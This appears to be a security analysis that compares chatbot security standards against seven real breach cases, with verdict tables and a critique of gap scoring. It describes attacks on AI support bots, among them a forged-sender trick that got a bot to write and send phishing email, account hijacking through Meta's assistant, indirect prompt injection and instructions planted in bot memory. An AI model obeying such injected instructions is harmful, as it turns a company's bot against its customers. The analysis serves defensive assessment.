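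Many support bots can email a customer a copy of the conversation. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, found that some of them could also be made to email strangers. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer-service bots and earned over $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws. De Ceukelaire convinced one bot that a request came from a genuine customer by forging the sender's address on an email. A simple instruction in the chat then led the bot to write a phishing email and send it from the company's own address.

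An assessor who lists the bot's tools would find this one if the operator counts the transcript feature as a tool. Many operators would not, because it seems to give customers only what they already have. Under the baseline, the operator could say that sending email is part of the bot's function. The AISVS draft is stricter because it lists external notifications among the actions that need human approval. Approving every transcript by hand would be excessive. A better fix is to send transcripts only to the address on the logged-in account and to copy the text from the stored conversation instead of having the model write it.

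Criminals used Meta's AI support assistant in a comparable way in the first week of June 2026 to hijack a number of high-profile Instagram accounts, according to *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (Madgula, 2026). The assistant was worth attacking because it could help people with their accounts.

### The verdicts

Each cell in the table answers the three questions in order: whether a requirement covers the failure, whether its wording forces a verdict of "not met", and whether an assessor would ordinarily have looked there. The Drift verdicts apply to a company that used the bot, not to Salesloft. The AISVS verdicts are based partly on its spring drafts.

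| Case | EN 304 223 | AISVS with ASVS | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHire: default password and missing access check | Yes / yes / possible | Yes / yes / likely | Yes / yes / unlikely |
| Drift: stolen tokens | Yes / arguable / likely | Partly / no / likely | Yes / no / possible |
| Lenovo: uncleaned output | Partly / arguable / unlikely | Yes / yes / likely | Partly / arguable / unlikely |
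| EchoLeak: indirect prompt injection | Partly / arguable / unlikely | Yes / arguable / possible | Partly / no / unlikely |
| Eurostar: unchecked messages and uncleaned output | Partly / arguable / possible | Yes / yes / likely | Partly / arguable / unlikely |
| 302.ai: open storage | Yes / yes / possible | Yes / yes / possible | Yes / yes / possible |
| Transcript emails: misuse of a tool | Yes / arguable / likely | Yes / arguable / likely | Partly / arguable / unlikely |

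AISVS and ASVS together do best against these breaches, mainly because their users test the application. Much of the benefit comes from ASVS, which covers the access check at McHire and the unsanitized output at Lenovo and Eurostar. A buyer who asked for AISVS alone would lose most of that benefit.

The McHire, Drift and 302.ai cases were failures of ordinary security that could have happened to a bot with no language model. In the Lenovo, Eurostar and transcript cases, attackers or testers used the model to deliver the attack, but ordinary software outside the model could have contained it. EchoLeak is the only one of the seven cases in which the main defence was a filter that had to recognise hostile language.

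The ordinary failures also exposed the most data, but prompt injection isn't necessarily a minor risk, because it can be harder to detect. A stolen token leaves traces in another company's logs, while someone whose parcel went to the wrong address may never learn that prompt injection was the cause.

### Why hindsight favours the standards

The table makes all three options look better than they would have in practice, because it matches requirements to flaws that are already known. An assessor starts with hundreds of requirements and doesn't know which one matters. Suppose a recruitment site has 200 functions that read or change records, one of them lacks an access check, and a tester has time to try 50 chosen at random. The tester has a 25% chance of finding the flaw, although "likely" in the table might suggest better odds.

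General requirements are also easy to stretch after a breach. Nearly any breach is a failure to "withstand" or "protect" something, so a baseline with a few broad provisions will seem to cover everything. The second and third questions only partly correct for this, because the person answering them also knows the outcome.

The choice of cases introduces a different bias. Outside researchers found six of the seven, and they tend to find flaws they can reach from a website in a few hours or a few weekends. Flaws deep inside a company's systems are less likely to appear. The table also omits breaches that a standard prevented, so it can't show how often each option works.

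### Threat lists and gap scores

Published lists of chatbot threats differ noticeably from what happened in these cases. Oras drew six threats from the research literature and named data poisoning, prompt injection and model extraction (copying a model by querying it) as the most critical. None of the seven cases involved model extraction or data poisoning in ETSI's sense. The most common remedy in that literature, reviewing and cleaning all prompts, would not have helped in the McHire, Drift or 302.ai cases.

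The difference comes largely from the method. Oras set out to study risks inherent to AI chatbots, searched one database for papers from 2024 onwards, and kept six papers on security risks from 196 results. The resulting list fairly reflects what those researchers wrote about, but it doesn't measure how often each kind of attack happens. Anyone who uses such a list to look for gaps in a standard will notice that the standard neglects model extraction long before they notice that it omits forgotten test accounts.

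Analysts sometimes express gaps as a percentage, which adds another problem. The verdicts for the baseline in the table can produce very different scores.

| Way of scoring the baseline on the seven cases | Score |
|---|---|
| Count "yes" as covered and "partly" as half | 79% |
| Count only "yes" as covered | 57% |
| Count only cases where the wording forces a finding | 29% |
| Also require that an ordinary assessment would probably look there | 0% |

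The cases and verdicts are the same in every row. Changing the list of cases would also change the scores. For example, splitting prompt injection into five threats would give it five times the weight. A gap score is therefore informative only if the analyst publishes the list of threats, the scoring rule and the verdicts. A buyer will usually learn more from the verdicts on the two or three threats that could hurt their bot than from the score.

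### What remains thinly covered

The baseline's clearest omission is a requirement to clean the model's output. Operators can fix this by also following ASVS, but other gaps are harder to close.

The baseline has no provision on what a bot remembers about a user across sessions. The AISVS draft requires separation between agents. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a flaw that showed in September 2026 why separation matters. But separation does not stop a hostile instruction that a bot saves on Monday from taking effect on Friday in the same customer's account. To test for this, an assessor has to plant a harmless instruction, end the session and return later, which few short assessments allow time for.

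The standards cover voice imitation even less. If the hospital added a telephone line to its booking bot and recognised patients by their voices, the baseline would count a cloned voice as an adversarial attack, but it does not specify how good a clone the system must resist. ETSI's draft for home assistants leaves open whether tests should include synthetic voices. Until a standard settles this, the hospital should not treat a recognised voice as proof of identity.

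The baseline's roles don't fit bots that talk to other bots well. ETSI defines end-users as employees and consumers, so the duties to inform end-users do not extend to another company's bot. That bot might count as an "affected entity", a term that covers apps and autonomous systems. But only one provision mentions affected entities, and it only recommends supporting them during and after a security incident. If an attacker took control of the courier's bot, the baseline would not require the courier to warn the retailer's bot.

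The baseline requires operators to tell end-users about security updates, but it only recommends helping them with an incident and sets no deadline for warning them about a breach. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August 2025, and Cloudflare received its notification three days later. Data protection law may require faster notice when personal data is involved. For everything else, such as stolen API tokens, the operator needs a deadline in its contract with the supplier.

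Some of these omissions are deliberate. OWASP states that AISVS is not a governance framework or a risk management method, and refers readers to NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and guides to the AI Act for governance. This division is fair, but it leaves the buyer to notice when none of the documents covers a subject, such as a supplier's duty to report stolen tokens.
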